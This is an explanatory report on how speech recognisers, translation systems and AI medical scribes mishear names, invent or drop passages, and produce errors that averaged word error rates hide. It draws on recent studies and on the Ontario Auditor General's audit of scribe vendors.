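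Training examples of a rare name are even scarcer in an uncommon accent. If one training recording in a million contains a certain street name, and one speaker in a hundred has a certain accent, only about one recording in 100 million will have both. A recogniser that correctly transcribes the name in an American accent, and everyday sentences in the less common accent, can still fail when a speaker with that accent says the name.

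### Biased and unbiased word error rate

Researchers who study rare words often split the WER in two. They choose a list of target terms, such as the names or jargon in the test, and calculate:

Biased WER (B-WER) = errors on target terms / number of target words

Unbiased WER (U-WER) = errors on all other words / number of other words

"Biased" here refers to biasing, the practice of making a recogniser favour a list of expected words, not to prejudice. The overall WER is the average of the error rates for words on and off the list, weighted by each group's share of the words.

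Haubert Klering, Cortes and colleagues apply this split to specialised terms in English and Portuguese in *A Dataset for Evaluating ASR on Specialized Vocabulary*, presented at the language resources conference LREC in May 2026. The dataset contains 13,846 utterances totalling 18.7 hours, or about five seconds each. Some of the material is synthetic and some comes from literature. The out-of-vocabulary rate reaches 100% in parts of the dataset.

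Haubert Klering and colleagues tested three versions of Whisper. On the hardest sets, the word error rate (WER) was 88 to 90% for specialised terms (B-WER) but as low as 6 to 19% for other words (U-WER). If specialised terms made up 2% of the words in a text, a B-WER of 90% and a U-WER of 6% would give an overall WER of 7.7%, which many buyers would accept.

Other recognisers share this weakness with Whisper. A master's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Industry Specific Jargon*, also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Canary-Qwen on terms from aviation, medicine and finance. It used the F1 score, which falls when a system misses terms or writes terms that nobody said. The lowest F1 was 43.5%, for highly specialised medical terms, which matters for drug names in clinical notes.

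### How a word list helps

Users often know in advance which unusual words are likely to come up. For example, a meeting has a list of participants, and a taxi company has a street map. Many recognisers accept a list of such words at run time, without retraining. If the recogniser is built on a large language model, an engineer can put the words in its text prompt. Alternatively, a boosting program can raise the score of a listed word whenever it roughly fits the sound. Developers can also add a component to the recogniser that reads the list.

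Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, compared two such components for Whisper with three speech models that take the list in a prompt. Their more accurate component works as follows:

1. It turns each listed word into a vector (a row of numbers that summarises the word).
2. It adds each listed word to the recogniser's vocabulary as a single unit, so that the recogniser no longer has to assemble the word from pieces.
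3. At every step, it compares the vectors with the recogniser's current state and gives each listed word a score.
4. The recogniser chooses between the listed words and its ordinary pieces according to these scores.

This removes much of the difficulty with spelling, because the list supplies the spelling.

The table shows error rates for this component on two of the test sets. Yodas is speech from YouTube, and its rare words are those that occur at least four times but in only one video. Earnings-21 is a set of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors, and its target words are names, acronyms and specialised terms. The "other words" on the list are target words from elsewhere in the same test set.

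| List given to the recogniser | Yodas, B-WER | Yodas, all words | Earnings-21, B-WER | Earnings-21, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.07% | 5.79% | 18.73% | 13.52% |
| The right words only | 5.73% | 4.86% | 9.79% | 12.30% |
| The right words and 250 others | 6.69% | 4.96% | 11.23% | 13.19% |
| 250 others, without the right words | 52.03% | 5.94% | 28.98% | 15.99% |

On Yodas, the right list eliminated 88% of the errors on rare words, but overall WER fell by less than one percentage point. Rare words had little effect on the average because there were so few of them. The rates in the first row imply that they made up only about 2% of the words, even though Huber and Waibel kept only utterances with at least one. A buyer who looked only at overall WER would have missed both the weakness on rare words and nearly all of the benefit of fixing it.

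The second row is a best case, because each list contained exactly the target words in the utterance. When Haubert Klering and colleagues similarly put the correct jargon in Whisper's prompt, B-WER fell by 50 to 70 percentage points. If the hardest sets improved by that much, roughly 20 to 40% of their specialised terms would still be wrong. In the street-name study, listing all 29 names in the prompt brought accuracy to only 76%, even though the right name was always on the list, and a real city has far more than 29 streets.

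### What a word list costs

Longer lists include more words that nobody says in a given recording, and recognisers sometimes insert them into the transcript. In the last row of the table, the list contained 250 irrelevant words and none of the relevant ones, and the results were worse than with no list. On Earnings-21, B-WER rose from 18.73% to 28.98%. Huber and Waibel attribute most of the additional errors to words falsely inserted from the list.

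The models that take the list in a prompt were even more sensitive to its length. On Yodas, VibeVoice-ASR had the lowest B-WER, 4.17%, when it received only the right words, but its B-WER was 27.92% when the list included 250 others. These models also did better on words near the beginning of the prompt. Huber and Waibel reduced the effect of long lists by first using another model to check whether each listed word occurred in the recording. That model kept 94 to 99% of the words that did occur, but it has to run a separate check for each listed word in every recording.

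Prompting can also harm the rest of the transcript. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) reports that putting 70 words in Whisper's prompt reduced the error rate on out-of-vocabulary words from 60% to 37.1% on average over 11 data sets. However, errors on unlisted words rose in all 11, and overall WER got worse in six. The paper also reports that additional training on how to use such lists largely fixed this.

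In *Contextual Earnings-22*, Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) give examples of the harm, taken from real investor calls. They tested six systems on 630 clips of 15 seconds, each centred on the name of a person, company or product. When given a list of names, all six systems recognised the names better, but overall word error rate improved only modestly for some and got worse for OpenAI's.

In one clip, the speaker says "Good morning Johan". A system from the company Argmax wrote "Yoran" without a list of names, and "Julien" with a list that included both Johan and Julien. WER counts one error in both cases, but the second is worse. A reader who sees "Yoran" may suspect a misspelling and work out who it was. Julien is another person on the same call, so a reader who sees "Julien" has no reason to suspect an error and cannot recover the right name.

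Other failures affected whole passages. Given the company name Sify, one version of Whisper dropped the start of a clip and then wrote "Sify" repeatedly. OpenAI's commercial service transcribed a question correctly without a list of names, but wrote the entire passage in Swedish when given the names Samarth, Agarwal and Citi. The Swedish transcript had all the names right, so a score on names alone would count it as a success. This is a good reason to keep publishing WER alongside that score.

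Durmus and colleagues chose these clips as illustrations, so the clips do not show how often such failures happen. More generally, the team found that systems tended to insert more names the speaker had not said when given a list of names for the whole one-hour call instead of only the names in each clip. The longer list is more realistic, because nobody knows in advance which names will come up in the next 15 seconds.

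### Names that nobody listed

A list can only help with the words on it. *Why Aren't We NER Yet?* (Szymański, Augustyniak and colleagues, 2023), a study of how well programs find names in transcripts, distinguishes types of name that a list can largely cover, such as places and first names, from types that it cannot, such as products and organisations. A fairly small number of first names accounts for most people, but new companies and products appear all the time, and a caller may mention one that the firm has never heard of.

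Making the list longer only partly solves the problem, because it adds false insertions and computing time. Barreiros, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Open-Vocabulary Keyword Spotting*, write that existing systems can handle only a few hundred terms before they become too slow, and they propose a system for much larger lists. Faster searching would let a taxi company load every street in the city, but it would not help with a misremembered street name or a new building that is not yet on the map.

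Some developers try to improve recognition of rare words without using a word list. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) describes a recogniser that reasons about the content of speech before transcribing it. It recognised both frequent and rare words more accurately than its baseline, but the baseline did better on listed words when it was given a list of 100. The paper notes that this comparison favours the baseline, since a list is not always available in practice.

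### How often names fail in ordinary use

These studies show that a recogniser with a low average error rate can be very bad at names and specialised terms, but not how often this spoils an ordinary transcript. Zhou and colleagues used names with almost no context and gave each name equal weight, although far more people presumably ask for a main road than for a side street. Haubert Klering and colleagues looked for terms that recognisers would not know. Durmus and colleagues cut their clips around names, and their test set contains about one name every seven and a half seconds.

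Choosing difficult material is reasonable when the aim is to find a weakness, because a random sample would contain too few names to study, but the choice greatly affects the result. For Yodas, Huber and Waibel selected words that occur in only one video, and Whisper's error rate without a list was almost ten times as high on those words as on all others (48.07% against 4.95%). For Earnings-21, the target words were the names, acronyms and special terms that the annotators had marked, and the error rate was only about one and a half times as high (18.73% against 12.69%). Many of those names will have been familiar. The Earnings-21 comparison is probably closer to what a business user would experience, though investor calls are only one kind of speech.

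The problem with names also looks milder in ordinary dictation. *Beyond Word Error Rate*, the dictation study by Mansoor and colleagues, counts an error whenever a word of a name is missing from the transcript. The largest gap in error rate between names and other words was under ten percentage points, and a gap of less than about seven would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The frequency of failures in use depends on the operational profile. Suppose a recogniser gets 44% of street names wrong. If one message in 50 contains a street name, it will get the street wrong in about 0.9% of all messages. On a taxi line where every caller gives a street, it will do so in 44%. These figures assume that the error rate in use matches the rate in the test, which it may not. A caller who says "I'm on Geary, near the park, by the hospital" gives the recogniser and the driver more information than one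 who says only "Geary", while street noise and a bad connection leave them with less. A taxi company can measure the error rate in use by comparing the streets its system wrote down with the ones callers meant in a random sample of its own calls.

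## Invented and missing passages in transcripts and translations

A speech recogniser that writes "Germany" for the street name "Alemany" still puts a word where the name belongs. But recognisers also invent whole sentences and leave out whole sentences that people spoke. Translation systems also invent and omit passages. Researchers call fluent output with no basis in the input a hallucination.

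Word error rate (WER) is a poor guide to hallucinations. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that it cannot be used to tell apart recognisers that hallucinate and ones that do not, because both can have similar WERs. WER is undefined for a recording of silence, because the formula divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero.

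### How a system writes text that has no source

Most current translation systems write piece by piece, as recognisers do. At each step, the system estimates

P(next piece | input, pieces already written)

for every piece it could write, and usually picks one of the most probable. The input determines what the text should say, and the earlier pieces help to make it grammatical. Clear speech leaves little doubt about the next piece. Silence, noise or an unfamiliar kind of speech hardly favours any piece over another, so the choice depends mostly on which pieces tend to follow each other in the training data. The output still reads well, because writing good English does not require any audio.

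One wrong word can lead a recogniser to invent a whole sentence. Suppose a speaker stops talking and the recogniser writes "Thank" instead of ending the transcript. It is then likely to continue with "you for watching", whatever the audio contains. Loops arise in a similar way. Once the system has written a phrase twice, it is more likely to write it a third time, and it may repeat it many times.

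The training data also influence which invented phrases appear. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) tested recognisers on older Dutch speakers and printed ten examples from the 50 transcripts with the highest WER. Five of the ten were unrelated to the speech in sound or meaning, and the study traces two of those to video transcripts in Whisper's training data. For translation, *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) notes that earlier evidence that systems rely too much on their own output came from an artificial set-up, in which researchers forced the system to start its translation with random words.

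The software around the recogniser often causes missing passages. A voice activity detector is a small program that estimates, many times a second, whether the audio contains speech. Developers use it to find pauses, and some also use it to discard silence so that the recogniser doesn't invent words for it. End-of-turn detection decides when the speaker has finished, for instance after 600 milliseconds of silence. If either mistakes quiet speech for silence, the words may never reach the recogniser, and nothing in the transcript marks the gap.

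### "Careless Whisper"

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study measuring hallucination in speech recognition. It used recorded interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder for people to express themselves. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 recordings of about one sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group without it.

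Checking every transcript by hand would have taken too long, so they relied on the fact that invented text often changes from one run to the next:

1. They sent every recording to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.
2. A program selected the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the human transcript.
3. The researchers reviewed the selected recordings and confirmed hallucinations in 187 of them.

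In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one to dip some sticks in egg wash.

The 187 recordings are 1.4% of the total. Of the about 26,280 individual transcripts, 312 (1.2%) contain a hallucination. This share is slightly lower because some recordings produced a hallucination only once. The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses hallucinations that are the same in both runs. It seems especially likely to miss stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching".

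Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text harmful, which is about one in 220 of all transcripts. In 19% the invented text contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, in 13% it contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and in 8% it imitated a broadcaster or sent the reader to a website. After a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". These errors are unrecoverable because an invented sentence contains no trace of what the speaker said, and often the speaker said nothing at that point. By contrast, a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins".

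The invented passages would also be hard to detect from an average. The recordings contain about 14 words each, so ten invented words in each of the 312 transcripts would add about 0.8 percentage points to the WER. A slightly higher number of harmless slips would raise it by the same amount.

Hallucinations occurred in transcripts of 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. When the researchers matched the two groups by age, education and other characteristics, the difference was somewhat larger, at 1.8% compared with 1.1%. They suspected that pauses explained the difference, because a detector found no clear speech in an average of 41% of each recording from people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group.

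The figures only partly support this explanation. Among people with aphasia, the non-speech share was 42.4% in recordings with hallucinations and 40.6% in recordings without them. In the control group, the shares were 16.2% and 15.4%. The study's regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once, implies that going from 15% to 41% non-speech raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. At the same non-speech share, aphasia raises the odds by about another 44%, although that estimate is not significant at the 5% level. Other features of the speech, such as unclear pronunciation, may therefore also matter.

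In December 2023, the researchers ran the 187 recordings again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from people with aphasia. Some improvement was to be expected, since they had chosen recordings that had already produced hallucinations. But 125 of the 187 had done so in both earlier runs, so chance cannot explain a fall to 12. The researchers attribute the improvement to a November 2023 update to Whisper. They also ran a random sample of 250 recordings and found one new hallucination, which gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 1.9%. That sample was too small to show how far the overall rate had fallen.

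Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the comparison favours the other services, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser might hallucinate on different ones.

### Text written over silence

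Hallucinations are easy to count in recordings without speech, because any text is wrong. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) tested Whisper on noises and natural sounds. According to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of these sounds, often subtitle phrases, fillers or spelled-out animal sounds.

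Other tests of the same version give quite different rates. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88% on their non-speech recordings, and 72.63% for a smaller version of Whisper. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, the dictation study by Mansoor and colleagues, large-v3 produced only a stray full stop or "so" for six of ten clips of silence or background noise, and nothing for the rest. Whisper-1, OpenAI's service for complete files, produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." OpenAI's streaming version produced no text. The rate clearly depends on the sounds, their length and how the developer runs the model, so a single figure for "Whisper's hallucination rate" means little without those details.

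Researchers have tried to fix the problem at several points:

- **After transcription.** Barański and colleagues compiled a list of the most common hallucinations and used it to remove them from transcripts. A list of this kind can remove "Thank you for watching", but not a new story about a boy with an umbrella, and it may delete a "thank you" that somebody really said.
- **By the timing of words.** *CrisperWhisper* (2024) is a version of Whisper that records precisely when each word occurs, so a program can delete words that supposedly lasted less than 50 milliseconds. It produced no harmful hallucinations on the recordings from "Careless Whisper", but it got into loops on ten of them, which this deletion is meant to remove.
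- **Inside the network.** *Calm-Whisper* (2025) traces most hallucinations on non-speech to three of the 20 attention heads in the part of Whisper that writes the text. An attention head selects which earlier information to use. Retraining just those three cut such hallucinations by over 80%.
- **During transcription.** Aparin and colleagues identified internal features that distinguish recordings with hallucinations from those without, and shifted those features while Whisper was running. The rate fell from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3 and from 72.63% to 14.11% for the smaller version, with a small increase in WER on speech.

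Even after the last of these remedies, large-v3 produced text for more than one in four recordings in which nobody spoke. *Calm-Whisper* regards hallucinations during speech as less of a problem, because reviewers can usually recognise and remove them. That is true of reviewers who listen to the recording, but someone who has only the transcript can spot only inventions that don't fit the context, such as a farewell to video viewers in the middle of an interview, and not plausible ones, such as a mention of an uncle.

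Newer recognisers also hallucinate during speech. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two large language models that accept audio. Both had consistently low hallucination rates on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. On CallHome, a noisier collection of telephone conversations, rates were as high as 20%, so a buyer who tested only on parliamentary speeches would have missed the problem.

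### How a speech detector loses whispered messages

Discarding silence before it reaches the recogniser is a simpler remedy than changing the network, and Mansoor and colleagues measured its drawbacks. They tested eleven systems in October and early November 2026, sending the audio in real time, as a microphone would. Zoom's WER on whispers was far higher than GPT-Live's, mainly because Zoom left out 28% of the whispered words and GPT-Live left out 1%.

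The team ran Whisper large-v3 in several ways to study the role of the detector. In some runs, the detector only found pauses where the audio could be cut, and Whisper received all of the audio. In others, the same detector also discarded any audio it classified as silence. The team compared two open detectors, Silero and TEN.

| How the team ran Whisper | WER, quiet English | WER, whispered English | WER, whispered, 107 other speakers | Silent clips with text (of 10) |
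|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silero finds pauses only | 8.3% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 6 |
| Silero also discards audio | 8.0% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 0 |
| TEN finds pauses only | 7.8% | 10.2% | 9.5% | 6 |
| TEN also discards audio | 7.2% | 10.7% | 14.4% | 2 |

Letting Silero discard audio slightly lowers the word error rate (WER) on quiet English and eliminates the text produced for silent clips, but it raises the WER on whispers from 10.1% to 51.4%, with 44.6% of the words missing. Among the 107 speakers in EARS, a public collection of normal and whispered readings, the number with a whispered WER of 20% or more rose from 20 to 62.

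Silero classified only 37% of the short slices of whispered audio as speech, compared with 79% for TEN. When Silero's threshold was lowered to keep more doubtful audio, the WER on whispered speech was still 41.1%. TEN seems the better choice for people who whisper, but it also classified more background conversation as speech, and the team did not test what Whisper outputs when given that conversation.

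### Lost words in commercial services

Like Zoom, two of AssemblyAI's commercial models and Qwen3-ASR, an open recogniser that the team ran on its own server, left out more than a quarter of the whispered words. The losses were concentrated in certain messages. For each of these four systems, five or six of the 16 whispered messages had a WER of at least 50%, and two to four were almost entirely lost. None of the other seven systems did this badly on any whispered message.

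End-of-turn detection was an obvious suspect, so the team changed the settings:

| System | Change | Whispered words missing |
|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | End-of-turn detection switched off | from 25.7% to 22.7% |
| Zoom | Waits for 5 seconds of silence instead of 0.6 | from 27.6% to 21.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | Less strict speech detection on the team's server | from 32.2% to 5.7% |

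Qwen's losses therefore came mostly from the team's own set-up. The turn settings explain only a small part of the losses for Zoom and AssemblyAI. These companies may run further speech detection that customers cannot see, so the test cannot show whether the words disappear before they reach the recogniser or inside it. The distinction hardly matters to users, who lose the words either way. Both AssemblyAI models cut off the last three or more words in four of the 16 whispered messages, and a sentence that stops early can look complete.

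The general pattern also holds on the EARS recordings, but the systems do not fall into the same two groups. The four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the whispered words. The team's own installation of Whisper had lost few words on the 16 messages but lost 10.4% on EARS. That was more than either AssemblyAI model lost, though the difference could be due to chance.

Background conversation had an even greater effect. On 100 audiobook sentences recorded with a distant microphone while several people were talking, every system had a WER between 38.7% and 94.9%, and missing words were the main cause for most systems. Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the sentences, though users will at least notice that error.

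### Losing one of two languages

Language settings can also remove whole passages. Mansoor and colleagues made 100 recordings by joining English clips to clips in ten other languages and dialects. They counted a language as lost if the transcript had fewer than 20% of its words. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and the team's Whisper lost the other language in 86 to 99% of the recordings. With both languages selected, they still lost it in 33 to 46%. GPT-Live lost it in 6 or 7% under either setting.

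Some users may want an English setting to leave out everything else. Cases where the transcript has no gap are more troublesome, because a program that searches for missing text would not find them. With English selected, Whisper translated the other language into English in 18% of the recordings where that language has its own script. With both languages selected, Deepgram replaced passages in that language with Latin letters in 34% of these recordings, often as strings of similar-sounding syllables.

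These recordings are harder to transcribe than most real conversations because the speaker changes along with the language. The pause between the clips also matters. ElevenLabs lost a language in 61% of one set of recordings when it completed the transcript in one block, and in 1% when it completed the text at every 300-millisecond pause. The team had inserted pauses of exactly that length between the clips.

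Some messages were useless because they were in the wrong script, even though the system may have recognised the words. Urdu and Hindi sound similar but are written in different scripts. Qwen transcribed 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in the Hindi script, even with Urdu selected. Zoom, which has no Urdu option, transcribed 19 of the 20 in Latin letters.

### What the dictation study can establish

The study also shows how easily testing many strata can produce false alarms. It made 13 comparisons between accuracy on names and accuracy on other words, covering eleven systems, two of which it also tested in a second setting. In six comparisons, the 95% confidence interval of the gap excluded zero, so each looked significant on its own. But if no system had a real gap and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%.

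The team therefore applied a Holm correction. This method sorts the comparisons from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/13, the next below 0.05/12, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Only Deepgram's gap remained statistically significant after the correction. When only the messages from a quiet room were counted, even Deepgram's gap could be due to chance.

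The other systems may still be worse on names than on other words. All 13 gaps are in the same direction, and a test with 183 name words can miss a real difference of several points. The losses on whispered speech were large enough to remain clear after the same correction.

The main limitation is that one team member read all of the team's own English recordings. EARS adds 107 voices but only one well-known passage, which may have been in some systems' training data. The study describes commercial services as they were in autumn 2026, and their operators can change them at any time.

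The authors work for a company that makes dictation software, is developing its own recogniser and has commercial relationships with some of the providers it tested. They paid for the study themselves. Their choice of settings could have favoured some systems, but they have published the code, the English recordings and every transcript, so others can check the scores.

### Translations detached from the source

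Translation systems invented passages before Whisper existed. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguished detached translations, which have little or nothing to do with the source, from oscillatory ones, which repeat words or phrases. They showed that particular kinds of faulty training data can produce both.

Hallucinations are so rare in ordinary translation that many early studies provoked them artificially, for example by adding errors to the source. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, worked with unaltered text instead and annotated more than 3,400 sentences for hallucinations and other critical errors. Annotation on that scale is not feasible for a hundred pairs of languages. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation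 Models*, therefore used programs to find the rare cases:

1. A program called ALTI+ measured how much the source sentence, as opposed to the words already written, contributed to each translation.
2. The researchers looked at translations between languages with plentiful training data, where the systems should do well, and set the threshold at the lowest 0.02% of source contributions.
3. They flagged any translation below that threshold and dropped those that other quality measures rated highly.
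4. To find loops, they compared the most frequent four-word sequence in the translation with the most frequent one in the source, and flagged the translation if its count was higher by at least two.

They applied this to M2M-100, a family of systems that translate directly between 100 languages, and to SMaLL100, a compact system derived from it. The table shows average hallucination rates for translation between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. "Low-resource" means little training data exists for the language pair.

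| System | Low-resource (16 directions) | Medium (38) | High-resource (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, small | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M, medium | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M, large | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

The way the threshold was set almost guarantees a very low rate in the last column, but it does not guarantee the contrast with the first. The large model's hallucination rate averages about 2.8% overall, and the 16 low-resource directions, a quarter of the total, account for 99% of that average. Hallucinations were concentrated even within this group, where the average rate was 11.22% but the median was only 2.19%, so a few directions must have been far worse than the rest.

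The small model hallucinated more than three times as often when translating out of English as when translating into it. Speakers of low-resource languages who receive information translated from English are therefore more exposed to hallucinations. In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained toxic language, and the researchers found exact copies of toxic hallucinations in the web data that had supplied the training text. Hallucination rates were not consistently higher on medical texts than on Wikipedia text.

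SMaLL100 had the fewest parameters but the lowest hallucination rate in low-resource language pairs. It was trained on the same number of sentences for every pair, and its decoder, the part that writes the translation, is small. Guerreiro and colleagues think this makes it rely more on the source text. Its translations were not necessarily better in other respects.

When hallucinated translations were sent to a second system, another M2M model often failed to correct detached translations, probably because it had learned from the same data. Systems from outside the M2M family, such as Meta's NLLB, did better.

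### Large language models as translators

ALTI+ needs access to a system's internal values, so Guerreiro and colleagues could not use it on ChatGPT. They compared ChatGPT with the other systems only on English sentences with small alterations, such as spelling mistakes. ChatGPT hallucinated less than any of the others in low-resource languages, at 0.059%, but hallucinated more in medium-resource languages, at 0.183%. It also failed in different ways, by writing in the wrong language, adding text or declaring that it could not translate the sentence. Users will notice a refusal, so it does less damage than a fluent translation that is unrelated to the source.

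Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, measured how often ALMA-7B-R, a large language model for translation built on Meta's Llama 2, hallucinates on unaltered text. They tested it on about half a million English news sentences for each of five target languages and flagged hallucinations with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones, but nobody checked how many hallucinations the measure had missed.

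ALMA's average hallucination rate was about 0.13%, but the rate was about 0.01% for German and 0.46% for Chinese. Chinese accounted for 73% of all the hallucinations. Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capital letters made hallucinations more likely.

For each hallucination, Tang and colleagues then had ALMA generate 40 alternative translations, picked the one closest in meaning to the source, and trained the model to prefer it to the hallucination. This reduced the hallucination rate by 96% on average, to about 0.005%, without a loss of general quality. In three languages not included in this training, the rate fell by 89%.

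All five of the main target languages have far more written text than the ones on which M2M did worst. Large language models still fail badly on some languages with very little written text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) looked at translations of Dinka, spoken mainly in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Hallucinations were common in both languages with every model. Medical conversations were especially affected. In many cases their entire output was invented, and a doctor could not use such a translation at all. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, and others were racist, sexist or violent, or spread misinformation. The study describes this analysis as preliminary and gives no hallucination rate.

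Because studies define hallucination differently, it is hard to say whether large language models have reduced the problem overall. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts any failure to follow the instruction to translate, including refusals and output in the wrong language. Other studies count only text unfaithful to the source. Added text, the subject of *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), creates another difficulty because a detector that looks for translations with little connection to the source may miss one that renders every sentence correctly and then adds another. None of these studies uses the same definition and detector for both conventional systems and current language models in low-resource languages, where M2M produced nearly all of its hallucinations.

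## AI-written medical notes and the Ontario audit

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. It typically combines a speech recogniser with a large language model, and errors can enter at every step:

1. The recogniser transcribes the conversation. It may mishear a drug name, miss quiet speech or attribute the patient's words to the doctor.
2. The language model turns the transcript into a structured note, with sections for the patient's history, the examination and the treatment plan. It may leave out a symptom or add something nobody said.
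3. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, but may overlook an error.
4. Other clinicians rely on the note. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) warns that they may copy an uncorrected error into later notes.

Word error rate (WER) measures only the first step, transcription. A scribe can omit or distort information even when the transcript is accurate, as the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* explains. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone consultation in which the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The scribe's note still included a physical examination section describing a rash, which a later reader would assume a doctor had seen.

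### A missing "null"

An AI scribe can reverse the meaning of a test result by dropping one word. At the end of August 2026, the press reported the case of a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning that they did not have demyelination, a form of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had the condition. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* adds that the result came from an MRI scan. Neither account makes clear whether the recogniser missed the word or the language model left it out.

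One missing word in a 1,500-word consultation adds about 0.07 percentage points to the word error rate. A reader also cannot recover the missing word, because nothing in "demyelination" suggests that another word came before it.

The case became known through Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients. Other patients reported a drug swapped for one with a similar name, a missing instruction to renew a migraine prescription, and a note with an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

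These reports show that errors get past clinicians, but not how often. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 stories from people who chose to send them in, and those with a bad experience were probably more likely to do so. One person said a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, but the questions were about attitudes, not errors. The organisation considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

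### How Ontario approved 20 scribes

Ontario approved 20 AI scribe vendors after a test in which every one of them submitted notes with errors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the tender so that doctors, nurse practitioners and other health professionals could buy from a list of pre-qualified vendors. The list took effect in April 2025, and its use is optional. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (12 May 2026) examined how the agency chose the vendors.

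In the first stage, vendors declared that they met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second, they received points. To score accuracy, Supply Ontario sent all vendors the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their systems on the recordings and submitted the notes, with a signed statement that they had not edited them. Medical professionals from the health organisations OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed whether the notes were accurate and complete.

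| Error in the notes | Approved vendors, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missing details of the patient's mental health problems, in at least one of the two notes | 17 |
| Missing details of the patient's mental health problems, in both notes | 6 |

Press accounts usually report that 17 vendors omitted information, while a graphic in the audit gives 6. The figures count different things, as the last two rows show.

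The inventions included referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. One note included the phrase "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recording. This invention is particularly dangerous because another doctor may not look for a lump if the record implies that somebody already has.

Accuracy made up 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, almost eight times as much. Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for any one criterion. The approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so a vendor with average scores would have passed even with zero for accuracy. The total score hid poor accuracy, just as an overall WER hides errors on names.

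Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy more weight, arguing that the scored criteria and the mandatory requirements together gave it enough. This is a weak defence, since vendors met the mandatory requirements by declaring that they did. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future tenders for AI systems.

It also agreed to consider live demonstrations, which would prevent vendors that run their own systems from processing a recording several times and submitting the best note. If a scribe had an independent 50% chance of naming the wrong drug in each draft, the chance that three drafts would all contain the error would be only 12.5%. The audit does not claim that any vendor selected notes this way, but the test could not have detected it.

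### The government's reply

Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes the reply of Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, that the hallucinations occurred while the government was evaluating the scribes, not in "operational use with doctors". Nobody's treatment depended on those notes, but such tests are meant to predict how a scribe will perform with real patients, and Ontario approved the vendors whose scribes made the errors. Their products may have improved since then, but showing that would require a new test.

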